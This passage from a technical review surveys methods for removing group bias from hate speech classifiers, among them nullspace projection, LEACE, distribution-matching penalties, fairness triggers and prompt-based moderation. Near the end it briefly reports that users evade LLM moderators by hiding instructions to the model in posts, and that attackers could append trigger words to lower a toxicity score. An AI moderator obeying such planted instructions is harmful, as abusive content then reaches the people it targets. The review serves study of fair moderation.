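For larger models, the closest evidence comes from recruitment. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) trained a small network to score applicants using ready-made representations of short biographies from nine models. A probe predicted gender from the original biographies with at least 96.9% accuracy, and from biographies without names, pronouns and titles with 74.5% to 80.2% accuracy, the highest figure being for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.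 Gradient reversal made the scores fairer mainly on the original biographies, and the researchers recommend using it in addition to removing the words. The data are synthetic, but the result suggests that deleting identity terms would remove even less group information from a large model's representations than from a small one's.

Adversarial training remains largely untested on the LLMs that platforms now use as classifiers. Wang and colleagues' 2025 comparison of debiasing methods for hate speech included no adversarial method and changed its LLMs' behaviour only through prompts. Operators who use a model through a company's API cannot access its weights or activations, so adversarial training is possible only for open models or for a small classifier built on representations that a company sells.

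## Removing group information from representations without an adversary

Adversarial training is often unstable, and it only requires that one adversary fail to predict the group from the encoder's representations. Other methods directly calculate which part of a representation reveals the group and remove it, or measure how much the groups' scores or representations differ and add that difference to the loss.

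### Projecting out the group direction

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), works on a finished classifier:

1. Run the training texts through the encoder to get a vector h for each.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the group from h. It calculates a weighted sum, w · h, and compares it with a threshold.
3. Scale w to length 1 and remove each vector's component along it: h′ = h − (w · h) w.
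4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the new vectors until no linear classifier predicts the group better than always guessing the most common one.
5. Retrain the hate speech classifier's final layer on the projected vectors, leaving the encoder as it is.

Suppose the group direction is w = (0.6, 0.8) and a text has the vector h = (2, 1). Then w · h = 2, and the projection gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has no component along w, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

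Suppose toxic texts differ from harmless ones along the direction (1, 0). The same projection turns this direction into (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8. Toxic and harmless texts are now 20% closer together, so random variation between texts causes more mistakes. If c is the cosine of the angle between the toxicity direction and the group direction, the remaining length is √(1 − c²). It drops to 0.44 when c is 0.9 and to zero when the directions coincide. Some overlap is likely in hate speech data because dialect and toxicity labels are correlated.

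Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, and with two groups, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors and found that gender was spread over dozens to hundreds of directions.

The final layer of most classifiers is linear, so it can't use group information after INLP. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this is not the same as equalized odds. They therefore suggest training the group classifier in each round only on texts with one randomly chosen label, which hides the group separately among harmless texts and among hateful ones.

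### Erasure in one step

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs no rounds. For two groups, let d be the difference between their average vectors, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vectors vary together. The general formula then simplifies to

h′ = h − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d].

This gives both groups the same average vector, so the representation and the group have zero covariance. According to *LEACE* (2023), the developer needs group labels to fit the formula but not to apply it to new texts. The formula changes the vectors less, in average squared distance, than any other linear way to reach zero covariance. If the numbers in h are uncorrelated and have equal variance, it removes a single direction, as in the example above.

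LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can predict a text's group with a lower loss, under standard losses such as cross-entropy, than one that ignores the text. But a linear score can still rank one group above the other when their averages are equal, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. Suppose 90% of texts in group A score −1 and 10% score 9, while 90% in group B score 1 and 10% score −9. Both groups average zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but a threshold of zero would flag 10% of group A and 90% of group B.

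A variant called SPLINCE also preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label, but this can't restore information that the erasure removed. In the two-dimensional example, SPLINCE would turn (2, 1) into (1.25, 0) and leave the toxicity direction at its full length of 1. If random variation is equal in all directions, though, SPLINCE would also make that variation 25% larger, so toxic and harmless texts would be no easier to separate than after the ordinary projection.

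### What a non-linear classifier can recover

After INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting the gender association of words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Such a gap can arise if, for example, group A's texts lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and group B's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates these groups, and their averages are equal, but multiplying the two numbers in each vector gives 1 for group A and −1 for group B.

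*Shielded Representations* (2023) therefore uses a neural network as the group classifier. Let g(h) be its logit, which is zero when it considers both groups equally likely, and ∇g the direction in which g rises fastest. Each vector moves to

h′ = h − g(h) ∇g / ‖∇g‖².

If g(h) = w · h, this is INLP's projection. When g is a neural network, ∇g differs from text to text, so the method can follow a curved boundary between groups and doesn't reduce the number of dimensions. But as with adversarial training, another network may still detect information that the first one did not.

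On the Founta tweets, INLP removed much of the dialect information, but classification accuracy fell sharply. Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, trained non-linear probes to predict the dialect from the representation. The best probe's balanced accuracy fell from 95.9% with ordinary fine-tuned BERT to 69.9% with INLP, while accuracy on the four hate speech labels fell from 84.8% to 71.6%. When they replaced the linear final layer with a small neural network, classification accuracy was only 42.2% and the probe's balanced accuracy was 91.7%. A neural network should do at least as well as a linear layer on the same vectors, so the training probably failed.

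INLP itself may not have caused most of the lost accuracy. On a second task, predicting people's occupations from short biographies, Kumar and colleagues' INLP classifier was 66.3% accurate, compared with 85.1% for fine-tuned BERT. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, quote an accuracy of 82.3% for INLP on the same task with an encoder fine-tuned beforehand, equal to that of their standard classifier. Kumar and colleagues may have applied INLP without fine-tuning the encoder first.

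### Matching the distributions of scores

MinDiff, a training method from Google, leaves the representation alone and penalises differences in the scores. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, use the loss

classification loss + λ · MMD(A, B),

where A and B are the scores of harmless texts in the two groups. Since only harmless texts count, the penalty pushes towards equal FPRs. Developers need group labels for only some of the training texts and for none afterwards.

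MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. It compares scores through a kernel, k(s, t) = exp(−(s − t)²/l²), which is 1 for identical scores and close to 0 for scores much further apart than l:

MMD = average k within A − 2 · average k between A and B + average k within B.

An earlier version of MinDiff penalised the correlation between score and group, which is zero whenever the groups have the same average score. Suppose every harmless text in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B's score 0.1 and half score 0.9. The correlation is zero, yet a threshold of 0.7 flags none of group A's texts and half of group B's. With l = 0.1, the average kernel value is 1 within group A, 0.5 within group B and almost 0 between the groups, so the MMD is 1.5 and the penalty still applies.

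Prost and colleagues compared the penalties on the census income data from the adversarial experiments. Without a penalty, the model was 84.5% accurate, with a 12-point FPR gap between men and women. With the MMD penalty, the gap fell below 1 point while accuracy stayed above 83%. The correlation penalty never brought the gap below 2 points, and accuracy fell to about 65% when that penalty was strongest. The best values of l were between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the spread of the scores.

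They also tried both penalties on a large production classifier, whose task they did not disclose. MMD left a smaller gap than the correlation penalty, but the protected group's FPR was still 2.82 times the majority's, compared with 5.22 times under the correlation penalty. Overall performance did not change.

For more than two groups, *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) compares each group's scores with the overall distribution. It adds a second penalty, computed on hateful texts, to aim for equalized odds. Training rarely brings the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to exactly zero, and *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) notes that a nonzero value gives no provable guarantee of fairness.

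MMD can also compare whole representations. Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022) did this on the Founta tweets in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*. The classifier's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.6%, and a probe's balanced accuracy in predicting the dialect fell from 93.0% to 87.3%. Adversarial training lowered the probe's balanced accuracy to 84.5%, with a classifier accuracy of 81.9%. MMD also did worse than adversarial training with every other way of training the model, sometimes by more than 20 points.

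### The Wasserstein penalty

Leteno and colleagues penalise the statistical dependence between two networks, one that performs the task and one that recognises the group. Write h_y and h_z for the vectors in their last hidden layers. The loss is

classification loss + β · W₁(p(h_y, h_z), p(h_y) p(h_z)).

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The first distribution consists of pairs of h_y and h_z from the same text, and the second consists of pairs shuffled between texts. If h_y carries no information about h_z, shuffling doesn't change the distribution and the penalty is zero.

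Training takes three steps:

1. Train the network that recognises the group, which the researchers call the "demonic" model, and freeze it. On the biographies, 1% of the training data was enough for 99% accuracy on gender.
2. Train a third network, the critic, to give higher outputs to real pairs than to shuffled ones. The difference between its average outputs estimates the distance.
3. Train the classifier to reduce the loss, alternating with step 2.

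The critic is still an opponent of sorts, although it measures dependence instead of guessing the group.

The researchers tested the method on tweet sentiment and on occupations, but not on hate speech. The tweet results below use the same skewed training data and the same combined gap between dialects as the adversarial experiments. The last column shows how accurately a probe predicts dialect. Most of the figures for other methods come from earlier papers.

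| Training | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.3% | 38.8 | 87.9% |
| INLP | 73.3% | 14.4 | 86.7% |
| Diverse adversaries | 75.6% | 9.6 | 78.8% |
| Contrastive learning | 75.8% | 11.9 | 54.2% |
| GATE, balanced data | 76.2% | 9.9 | 100.0% |
| Wasserstein, β = 1 | 75.2% | 8.6 | 86.9% |
| Wasserstein, β = 5 | 71.4% | 6.3 | 81.1% |
| Wasserstein, β = 100 | 67.9% | 5.3 | 83.0% |

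With β = 1, the method closed most of the gap, although dialect remained almost as easy to recover as before. Contrastive learning hid dialect almost completely, but it left a larger gap than GATE, which feeds the group into the classifier and didn't hide dialect at all. As with adversarial training, a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how equal the errors are.

The table leaves out β = 0.1, a setting that shows how selecting for both accuracy and fairness can lead to a poor classifier. The researchers picked the version with the best combination of the two, which came from the start of training and had a gap of 0.5 points but an accuracy of 50.4%, close to guessing.

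On the biographies, the gap between men and women fell from 14.9 to 11.0 points, and accuracy stayed at about 82%. With representations from a newer and much larger model, SFR-Embedding-2_R, the gap fell from 13.9 to 10.0 points, and accuracy fell from 85.5% to 85.2%.

The demonic model can also learn the group from a different dataset. When it learned gender from 8,640 artificial sentences, the gap on the biographies was 11.1 points, almost as small as before. This would be useful for hate speech detection, but the researchers had no second dataset to try it with dialect.

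The theoretical guarantee is also weaker for dialect. Leteno and colleagues prove a bound that includes the demonic model's error rate. For two equally common groups, the bound allows the shares flagged to differ by up to four times that error rate, even if the predictions are independent of the predicted group. This is 4 percentage points for gender but 46 for dialect, which the demonic model predicted with only 88.5% accuracy.

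### Filters for groups absent from the training data

New targets of abuse keep appearing, and a filter trained to hide information about one group may not work for another. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (Chen, Risius and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with GetFair, which uses each group's name to build a separate filter for that group.

A filter is a one-layer network that takes a post's representation and returns a version meant to reveal less about the group. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the filter's weights from the average of pretrained word vectors for the group's name, so it can also produce filters for groups that never occurred in training. A full filter would have 65,792 weights, so the hypernetwork produces them as a product of three small matrices, which takes only 514 numbers on one dataset. If a post mentions several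 groups, GetFair averages the weights of their filters and applies the resulting filter once.

Training does involve an adversary, which tries to tell from the filtered representation which groups a post concerns. The loss for the encoder, hypernetwork and hate speech classifier is

L_hate + γ · L_imitation + μ · L_alignment − λ · L_group,

where L_hate is the ordinary classification loss and L_group is the adversary's loss. The other two terms are new:

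- L_imitation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the classifier's predictions with and without the filter. It is meant to stop the filter from discarding what the classifier needs.
- L_alignment is Σ (cos(t, t′) − cos(θ, θ′))² over pairs of groups, where t and t′ are the word vectors of their names and θ and θ′ the weights of their filters. It gives groups with similar names similar filters, so a new group's filter resembles those of related groups.

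Chen and colleagues tested GetFair on Civil Comments and on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus (MHS), a set of posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. In each test, they held two groups out of training and tested on posts that mentioned those groups. Half of the test posts were hateful. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then the average distance of the groups' false positive and false negative rates from the overall rates, in points.

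| Method | Civil Comments: Muslim, white | Civil Comments: female, black | MHS: religion, sexuality | MHS: age, disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THSD | 59.5 / 0.7 / 5.4 | 65.9 / 0.1 / 8.4 | 63.2 / 0.7 / 1.2 | 64.2 / 3.4 / 5.2 |
| FairReprogram | 68.9 / 1.8 / 5.6 | 71.0 / 0.5 / 8.8 | 64.7 / 4.0 / 9.8 | 70.6 / 2.5 / 1.2 |
| SAM | 63.9 / 13.0 / 13.5 | 61.7 / 16.1 / 15.4 | 70.5 / 17.3 / 23.3 | 63.5 / 13.1 / 14.1 |
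| LWBC | 50.7 / 1.4 / 2.1 | 43.5 / 2.0 / 6.7 | 50.5 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 59.6 / 10.8 / 10.0 |
| FEAG | 62.4 / 0.3 / 3.6 | 64.3 / 0.6 / 8.6 | 59.2 / 2.0 / 5.3 | 66.9 / 5.1 / 4.0 |
| GetFair | 73.7 / 0.3 / 0.9 | 77.8 / 0.1 / 5.7 | 71.1 / 0.8 / 0.4 | 70.7 / 0.2 / 1.2 |

THSD regularises the influence of individual words, SAM masks misleading ones, LWBC uses a committee of classifiers to reweight examples, and FEAG trains on augmented data. FairReprogram adds a fairness trigger to the input.

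GetFair was the most accurate in all four tests and had small gaps in most of them. Some rivals' small gaps mean little because those models flagged either few posts or most of them. Judging by their accuracy and F1 in the first test, THSD caught about 23% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless ones, while LWBC flagged nearly 90% of all posts. GetFair caught about 70% and wrongly flagged 22%, so its 0.3-point FPR gap is more impressive than the same gap for FEAG, which flagged very few posts.

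The comparison lacks an ordinary BERT classifier, so it can't show how much accuracy GetFair loses. The summary measure of fairness also makes GetFair look fairer than it is, because it is the harmonic mean of the two gaps, which stays close to the smaller one. In the second test, gaps of 0.1 and 5.7 points gave a score of 0.0023, although GetFair clearly missed attacks on some groups more often than on others. The fourth test had only 559 posts.

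Removing the alignment term made the harmonic mean about ten times worse on Civil Comments and nearly three times worse on MHS, which supports the idea that similar groups should have similar filters. Removing the imitation loss lowered F1 only from 0.726 to 0.719 and from 0.659 to 0.644, so that term helps accuracy only a little. Filtering a post separately for each group and then averaging the representations reduced F1 to 0.385 and 0.487.

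A site would also have to know which groups a post mentions before it could choose a filter. Chen and colleagues used labels from human annotators, and a system that identified the groups automatically would make additional mistakes.

### Modules that an operator can switch off

Debiasing usually changes the whole model permanently. A site might want debiased scores for automatic deletion but the original scores for a queue that moderators read. Several researchers have therefore put the debiasing into a separate module and tested it on the Founta tweets, using dialect to define the groups.

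Kumar and colleagues use adapters, small networks added to a frozen BERT. One adapter learns the hate speech task, another learns to hide dialect through gradient reversal, and a fusion layer combines their outputs. The operator can switch the debiasing off by using the task adapter's output directly.

Hauzenberger and colleagues store the debiasing as a sparse list of changes to the model's weights. The operator can run the model with the original weights, θ, or with the changes added, θ + δ. A penalty on the number of non-zero changes kept those for dialect to 0.18% of the weights, or about 200,000 numbers, most of them in the upper layers. The results below are for adversarial training.

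| Study | Training | Accuracy | Probe for dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Standard | 84.8% | 95.9% |
| | Whole model debiased | 84.2% | 73.0% |
| | One adapter for both tasks | 83.3% | 78.0% |
| | Separate adapters | 84.8% | 73.5% |
| Hauzenberger | Standard | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| | Whole model debiased | 81.9% | 84.5% |
| | Weight changes learned with the task | 81.2% | 75.4% |
| | Weight changes learned afterwards | 81.3% | 66.0% |

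The modules reduced accuracy by less than one point and hid dialect about as well as debiasing the whole model, or better. But the two teams, which share members, got very different results from debiasing the whole model on the same dataset, so small differences between methods deserve little weight. Neither paper's main comparison includes error rates by dialect. Kumar and colleagues concede that their method does not directly ensure balanced treatment of groups, and the tweet sentiment results are a reason not to infer balanced treatment from the probe results.

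Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, replace the switch with a dial, ω. Their module multiplies each number in the representation by a gate,

gate = 1 − log₂(ω + 1) / (1 + eᵛ),

where v is a value that the module calculates from the text. At ω = 0 every gate is 1 and the model is unchanged. For v = 0, the gate falls to 0.71 at ω = 0.5 and to 0.5 at ω = 1. The module trains only at full strength, but intermediate settings still removed group information gradually. Across hate speech and two other classification tasks, Masoudian and colleagues report that it hid the group better than comparable methods while mostly preserving performance.

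### Editing activations in language models

Activation steering changes a language model's internal vectors while it runs, without retraining it. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) applies it to GPT-2 Large. The method first uses linear probes to find the layers where biased and neutral sentences are easiest to tell apart. It subtracts the average vector of the biased sentences from that of the neutral ones and adds a multiple of the difference while the model generates text. *FairSteer* (2025) applies a correction only when a linear probe detects bias in the current vector. One of its test questions is whether a 58-year-old or a 28-year-old forgot a meeting, when the text gives no way to know.

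*MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a concept by steering is a special case of LEACE, a linear erasure method, when the vectors have zero mean and uncorrelated components with equal variance.

All three papers concern generative models, and the tests of steering for bias use writing and question answering rather than toxicity classification. An operator with an open model could try the same edit on dialect, but LEACE's guarantee covers only a linear classifier applied directly to the edited vectors. In a language model, many non-linear layers follow an edit in a middle layer, and they could recover the dialect much as the small neural network recovered gender after INLP.

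## Reprogramming a fixed classifier through its input

Most of the methods described so far change a classifier's weights or the vectors inside it. An operator may have no access to either, or may not want to pay for retraining a large model. Model reprogramming changes only the classifier's input. In an early demonstration, researchers computed a pattern that, when added to a picture, made an image classifier count squares instead of naming objects.

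*Fairness Reprogramming* (Zhang et al., 2022) used the same idea to make a trained classifier fairer. Its method, FairReprogram, adds the same short string, called a fairness trigger, to every text before the classifier reads it.

### Tuning the trigger

BERT begins by looking up a vector for each word in a text. The trigger is a few extra vectors after the last word. Each one is

δᵢ = E vᵢ,

where E is BERT's table of word vectors and vᵢ is a list of weights, one for each word in the vocabulary, that add up to 1. In the soft version, the weight can spread over many words, so δᵢ is a blend that matches no real word. In the hard version, all the weight goes to one word, which gives a readable string such as "paul long course parish body". The usual length is five positions. For the standard version of BERT, a soft trigger of that length consists of 3,840 numbers, while the model has about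 110 million weights.

Let f be the frozen classifier, x̃ the text with the trigger attached, and d an adversary that guesses the group from the classifier's output and the true label. The objective is

min over δ, max over d, of L(f(x̃), y) − λ · L(d(f(x̃), y), z),

averaged over a set of tuning texts. Adversarial training with the true label has the same objective, but there the encoder and classifier change, and here only δ does. If the adversary sees the output without the true label, the method aims for demographic parity instead of equalized odds.

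Tuning repeats three steps:

1. Attach the current trigger to a batch of texts and run the classifier.
2. Adjust the adversary to guess the group better.
3. Work out how small changes in the trigger would affect both losses, and adjust it to lower the classifier's loss and raise the adversary's.

The third step traces the effect of each change through the whole network. Tuning the trigger this way therefore requires read access to the classifier's weights, even though the method never alters them.

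### Why one constant can work for every text

It seems odd that one fixed string could correct a classifier's treatment of comments about many different groups. Zhang and colleagues explain it as false evidence. Suppose that some words in a text, x_y, depend only on its label and the others, x_z, only on its group. The classifier's prediction then has the form

ŷ = h(P(y | x_y), P(z | x_z)),

where both probabilities reflect the training data. The second one causes the bias, because it lets the classifier use the group to predict the label. A trigger made of group words changes only that second probability. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of one group against another by

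P(trigger | first group) / P(trigger | second group).

In an example with two groups, the words of one comment make it 90% likely to be about Muslims, and the words of another make it 90% likely to be about Christians. Adding a trigger that is 10,000 times as common in text about Christians as in text about Muslims raises the probability of "Christian" from 10% to 99.91% for the first comment and from 90% to 99.999% for the second. The difference between the comments shrinks from 80 points to less than 0.1, so the classifier can hardly use it. A weaker trigger, only ten times as common in text about Christians, would raise the probabilities to 53% and 99%.

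Under the theorem, the mutual information between ŷ and the true group, given y, approaches 0 as P(z | trigger) approaches 1 for some group z. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and a value of 0 here means that equalized odds holds. Once the group probability is the same for every text, ŷ depends only on the words x_y, which depend only on the label. Among texts with the same label, ŷ is therefore unrelated to the group.

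The proof needs several assumptions:

- No word signals both the label and the group. Slurs violate this, since a slur is evidence of an attack and of its target. AAE probably violates it too, because the classifiers have learned to treat some of the dialect's ordinary words as abuse.
- The label words are independent of one another given the label, and the group words are independent given the group.
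- Texts with overwhelming evidence against the trigger's group are rare. If the words of a comment favour "Muslim" by a million to one, the trigger in the example leaves it with only a 1% probability of being about Christians.
- The function h is continuous, so a tiny change in the group probability can't cause a jump in the prediction.
- The classifier never encountered the trigger in training.

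The method depends most on the last assumption. If every training text ended in the same trigger, the trigger would appear equally often with every group and be evidence for none of them, so the classifier would learn to ignore it. An operator who later retrains the classifier on logged texts should therefore remove the trigger from them first.

To check the explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise which religion a comment mentions and ran it on three hard triggers on their own. It gave "same diocesan bula rev proceedings" a 96% probability of being about Christians and "paul long course parish body" 98%. The third trigger, "soto cc rib hebrew armenian", got 51% for Christians and 81% for religions other than Christianity and Islam (the probabilities don't have to add up to 100%). Two of the three triggers strongly indicate a single group, as the theorem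 requires. The third indicates one less clearly, yet it lowered the toxicity score of the paper's example comment the most.

### Results on Civil Comments

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on 223,858 comments and tuned the trigger on another 45,180. They measure the gap as half the sum of FPED and FNED. One baseline trains BERT from the start with the same adversarial objective, and another fine-tunes the finished classifier on the tuning set. Four others change only the verdicts or scores. Equalized odds post-processing finds the changes by solving a linear program, and its calibrated version relaxes the equalized odds requirement so that scores stay meaningful. Reject option changes uncertain verdicts in favour of minority groups. Disparate impact removal adjusts the scores while preserving their order.

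| Method | λ | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | – | 92.3% | 0.054 |
| Soft trigger | 0 | 92.0% | 0.040 |
| | 0.1 | 91.6% | 0.026 |
| | 10 | 91.8% | 0.042 |
| | 50 | 91.7% | 0.011 |
| Hard trigger | 0 | 92.0% | 0.039 |
| | 200 | 90.7% | 0.023 |
| | 1,200 | 90.1% | 0.014 |
| Adversarial training | 1 | 91.9% | 0.023 |
| | 20 | 88.8% | 0.000 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 0.4 | 92.5% | 0.041 |
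| | 1 | 88.8% | 0.000 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | – | 91.5% | 0.031 |
| Calibrated version | – | 92.2% | 0.057 |
| Reject option | – | 87.4% | 0.101 |
| Disparate impact removal | – | 92.2% | 0.034 |

The best soft trigger cut the gap from 0.054 to 0.011 and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Two baselines closed the gap completely, but their accuracy was 88.8%. A classifier that never flags anything would score 88.7%, so those two most likely closed the gap by flagging almost nothing.

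The standard classifier is 3.6 points more accurate than one that flags nothing. That margin falls to 3.0 points with the best soft trigger and to 1.4 with the hard trigger that has the smallest gap. The paper reports neither F1 nor the error rates behind the gap, so some of the improvement, especially for the hard trigger, could come from flagging fewer comments of every kind.

The fairness penalty also explains less of the improvement than a comparison of the first and fifth rows would imply. With λ = 0, the input is tuned only for accuracy, yet the gap still fell to 0.040. This is probably because the researchers chose the best version of the standard classifier by its validation accuracy, and the best version of every other method by its validation gap. About a third of the total improvement may therefore not come from the penalty. Raising λ didn't reliably reduce the gap, as λ = 10 left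 a larger gap than λ = 0.1. The result of 0.011 is the best of five settings and has a standard deviation of 0.010 over three runs.

The standard classifier also had little bias to remove. The gap is the sum of the differences for all groups, so the classifier's error rates for a group were on average at most 2.7 points from the overall rates. A trigger that works here might not work on the much larger gaps that other researchers have found between dialects.

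### Tuning data, length and other classifiers

The trigger has few numbers to tune, so it should need few examples. These are the gaps after tuning on smaller and smaller parts of the tuning set:

| Comments used for tuning | Soft trigger | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 45,180 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| 4,518 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 452 | 0.033 | 0.060 |
| 45 | 0.044 | 0.060 |

Fine-tuning reduced the gap to zero only with all the data, and its accuracy was then 88.8%. With a tenth of the data or less, it was no better than the standard classifier, while the trigger still helped and kept accuracy near 92%. However, choosing the version with the smallest gap also requires comments with group labels, and the validation set contains another 45,180. An operator with only 452 such comments in total would have a harder time.

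A trigger of one word hardly worked, leaving a gap of 0.051. Two words reduced the gap to 0.038, five to 0.011 and twenty to 0.004. This fits the explanation, since each additional group word multiplies the false evidence. Accuracy was 92.0% with one word and 91.0% with twenty.

The triggers worked about as well on a second BERT classifier that differed only in its random starting point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an operator who can't see a classifier's weights could train a substitute, tune a trigger on it and use that trigger on the original. But the text experiment is an easy test of this, because both classifiers used the same model and training data. They tried a different network and task only with photographs of faces, where the trigger still narrowed the gap but reduced accuracy more.

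They also tested triggers without access to the weights, estimating the effect of each change by querying the classifier. This made the classifier fairer but much less accurate, and they again tested only on photographs. Text services accept words but not vectors, so only a hard trigger would work there, and hard triggers did worse than soft ones on Civil Comments.

### What a "Christian" trigger does to attacks on Muslims

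In one of the paper's examples, annotators considered the comment "muslims need to take a look in the mirror" harmless. The standard classifier scored it at 0.149, and the three triggers lowered the score to between 0.054 and 0.073. The relative drop is large, but a site with a threshold of 0.5 would have published the comment with or without the triggers.

The same mechanism must affect hateful comments about Muslims. Suppose that 20% of comments about Muslims and 10% of those about Christians are toxic in the training data, and that a comment's wording multiplies the odds of toxicity by five. A classifier that takes the group into account scores the comment 0.56 if it is about Muslims and 0.36 if it is about Christians. With a strong "Christian" trigger, it scores 0.36 in either case. At a threshold of 0.5, the site no longer flags the comment about Muslims, whether it is a real attack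 or a harmless remark.

This satisfies equalized odds by catching fewer attacks on Muslims, which is levelling down. A trigger that signalled "Muslim" would also equalize the groups, by raising the scores of comments about Christians. The operator can partly undo either shift by moving the threshold for everyone. It would be sensible to move it after tuning and compare how many attacks on each group the classifier catches before and after.

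Some attacks are hateful because of the group they name. A demand that the police watch every mosque reads differently from the same demand about every church. If the trigger makes the two indistinguishable to the classifier, moving the threshold cannot separate them.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how their triggers affect the detection of attacks on particular religions. The best evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested FairReprogram on groups absent from training. In both Civil Comments tests, its false negative rates varied between groups much more than its false positive rates did. Those are harder conditions than the trigger was made for, but the pattern is what one would expect if the trigger protects harmless comments better than it preserves detection of attacks.

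Users could also abuse a hard trigger. On a site that uses the same classifier without the trigger, someone could type "parish" and "diocesan" after an attack to lower the attack's score.

### Written instructions to a language model

A soft prompt, the method most similar to the soft trigger, is a series of trainable vectors that go into a model with the text while the model's weights stay frozen. *Soft-prompt Tuning for Large Language Models to Evaluate Bias* (2023) uses soft prompts to measure bias rather than remove it. The vectors amount to about 0.003% of the model's weights. Because results vary from run to run, the researchers tuned fifteen prompts from different random starting points.

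Moderators mostly use prompts in plain words. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that this lets a platform change its rules by editing the text, with no retraining. But the verdicts can also change with the structure and formatting of the prompt. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that users can evade such systems, for instance by hiding instructions to the model in a post, and concludes that written rules are too unstable to rely on alone.

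An instruction can describe what should count as hate speech, whereas a fairness trigger has to give the model misleading information about the text. But whether error rates are equal depends on thousands of classifications, and the model classifies one comment at a time. A request to be fair doesn't specify which classifications should change, or in which direction.

In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), researchers at Google tested whether asking a language model to be fair reduces its bias on Civil Comments. They asked PaLM 2, a language model from 2023, whether each comment was toxic and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The false positive rate was 1.89 times as high for comments about Muslims as for comments about Christians, and 1.48 times as high for comments about Jewish people. They then added a sentence asking the model to be as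 fair as possible in general, towards religious groups, or towards the one group in question. Each sentence either left the ratio high or lowered both the ratio and AUC, and the false positive rate for both groups remained about 40% higher than for Christians. Correcting the model's scores afterwards worked better.

The researchers tried only a few prompts and acknowledged that others might find prompts that work. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 comparison, a single sentence against stereotypes did narrow the FPR gaps of several small models, but it sometimes widened the FNR gaps.

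### Definitions and personas

A more specific instruction is to define hate speech and list the protected groups. Wang and Song did this with their four models in September 2026, and their results show that a model can apply the list unevenly. Although the definition included sex, DeepSeek Flash classified "I really am just going to murder that woman" as a threat to an individual, while it classified the same sentence about each of the other six groups as hate speech. Eight of its nine remaining misses on women came with a similar explanation, that the text did not attack a group or was a personal matter.

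Omissions from the list had a stronger effect. Once Hy4 Preview had the definition, it missed 13 attacks on immigrants that it had previously caught, on the grounds that the definition didn't list immigrants. Its excess FNR for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A platform that lists protected groups in its prompt should therefore check how well the model detects attacks on groups that aren't listed.

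Another approach is to tell the model who it is. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify 1,200 machine-written statements about six groups, taking the part of a member of the group or an outsider. Short personas only named an identity. For detailed ones, the system looked up background on Wikipedia and invented a character. This is the share of hateful statements that each version missed:

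| Group | No persona | Short, member | Short, outsider | Detailed, member | Detailed, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 33.3% | 42.2% | 44.4% | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Mexicans | 62.1% | 69.9% | 72.8% | 46.9% | 45.9% |
| Muslims | 47.8% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 59.5% | 70.2% |
| Jewish people | 49.5% | 60.2% | 60.2% | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| LGBTQ people | 59.6% | 64.9% | 74.5% | 37.2% | 31.9% |
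| Women | 45.7% | 59.8% | 68.5% | 31.5% | 50.0% |

Short personas made the model miss more attacks on every group and lowered F1 in all six cases. The model usually missed fewer attacks when the persona belonged to the targeted group than when it was an outsider, the result Gajewska and colleagues emphasise. With detailed member personas, the model caught more attacks on four of the groups than it did with no persona, but missed more attacks on Muslims and Jewish people. The gap between the best- and worst-protected groups grew from 29 points to 33 with member personas and to 52 with outsider personas.

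The invented characters are themselves a risk. For a post saying that only people born in the United States should be allowed to live there, the system produced a devout Catholic from a small town who favours stricter border controls, so the verdict depends on the model's stereotype of a Catholic. With the detailed "straight" persona, the system also wrongly flagged 22.8% of harmless statements about LGBTQ people, compared with 2.8% without a persona.

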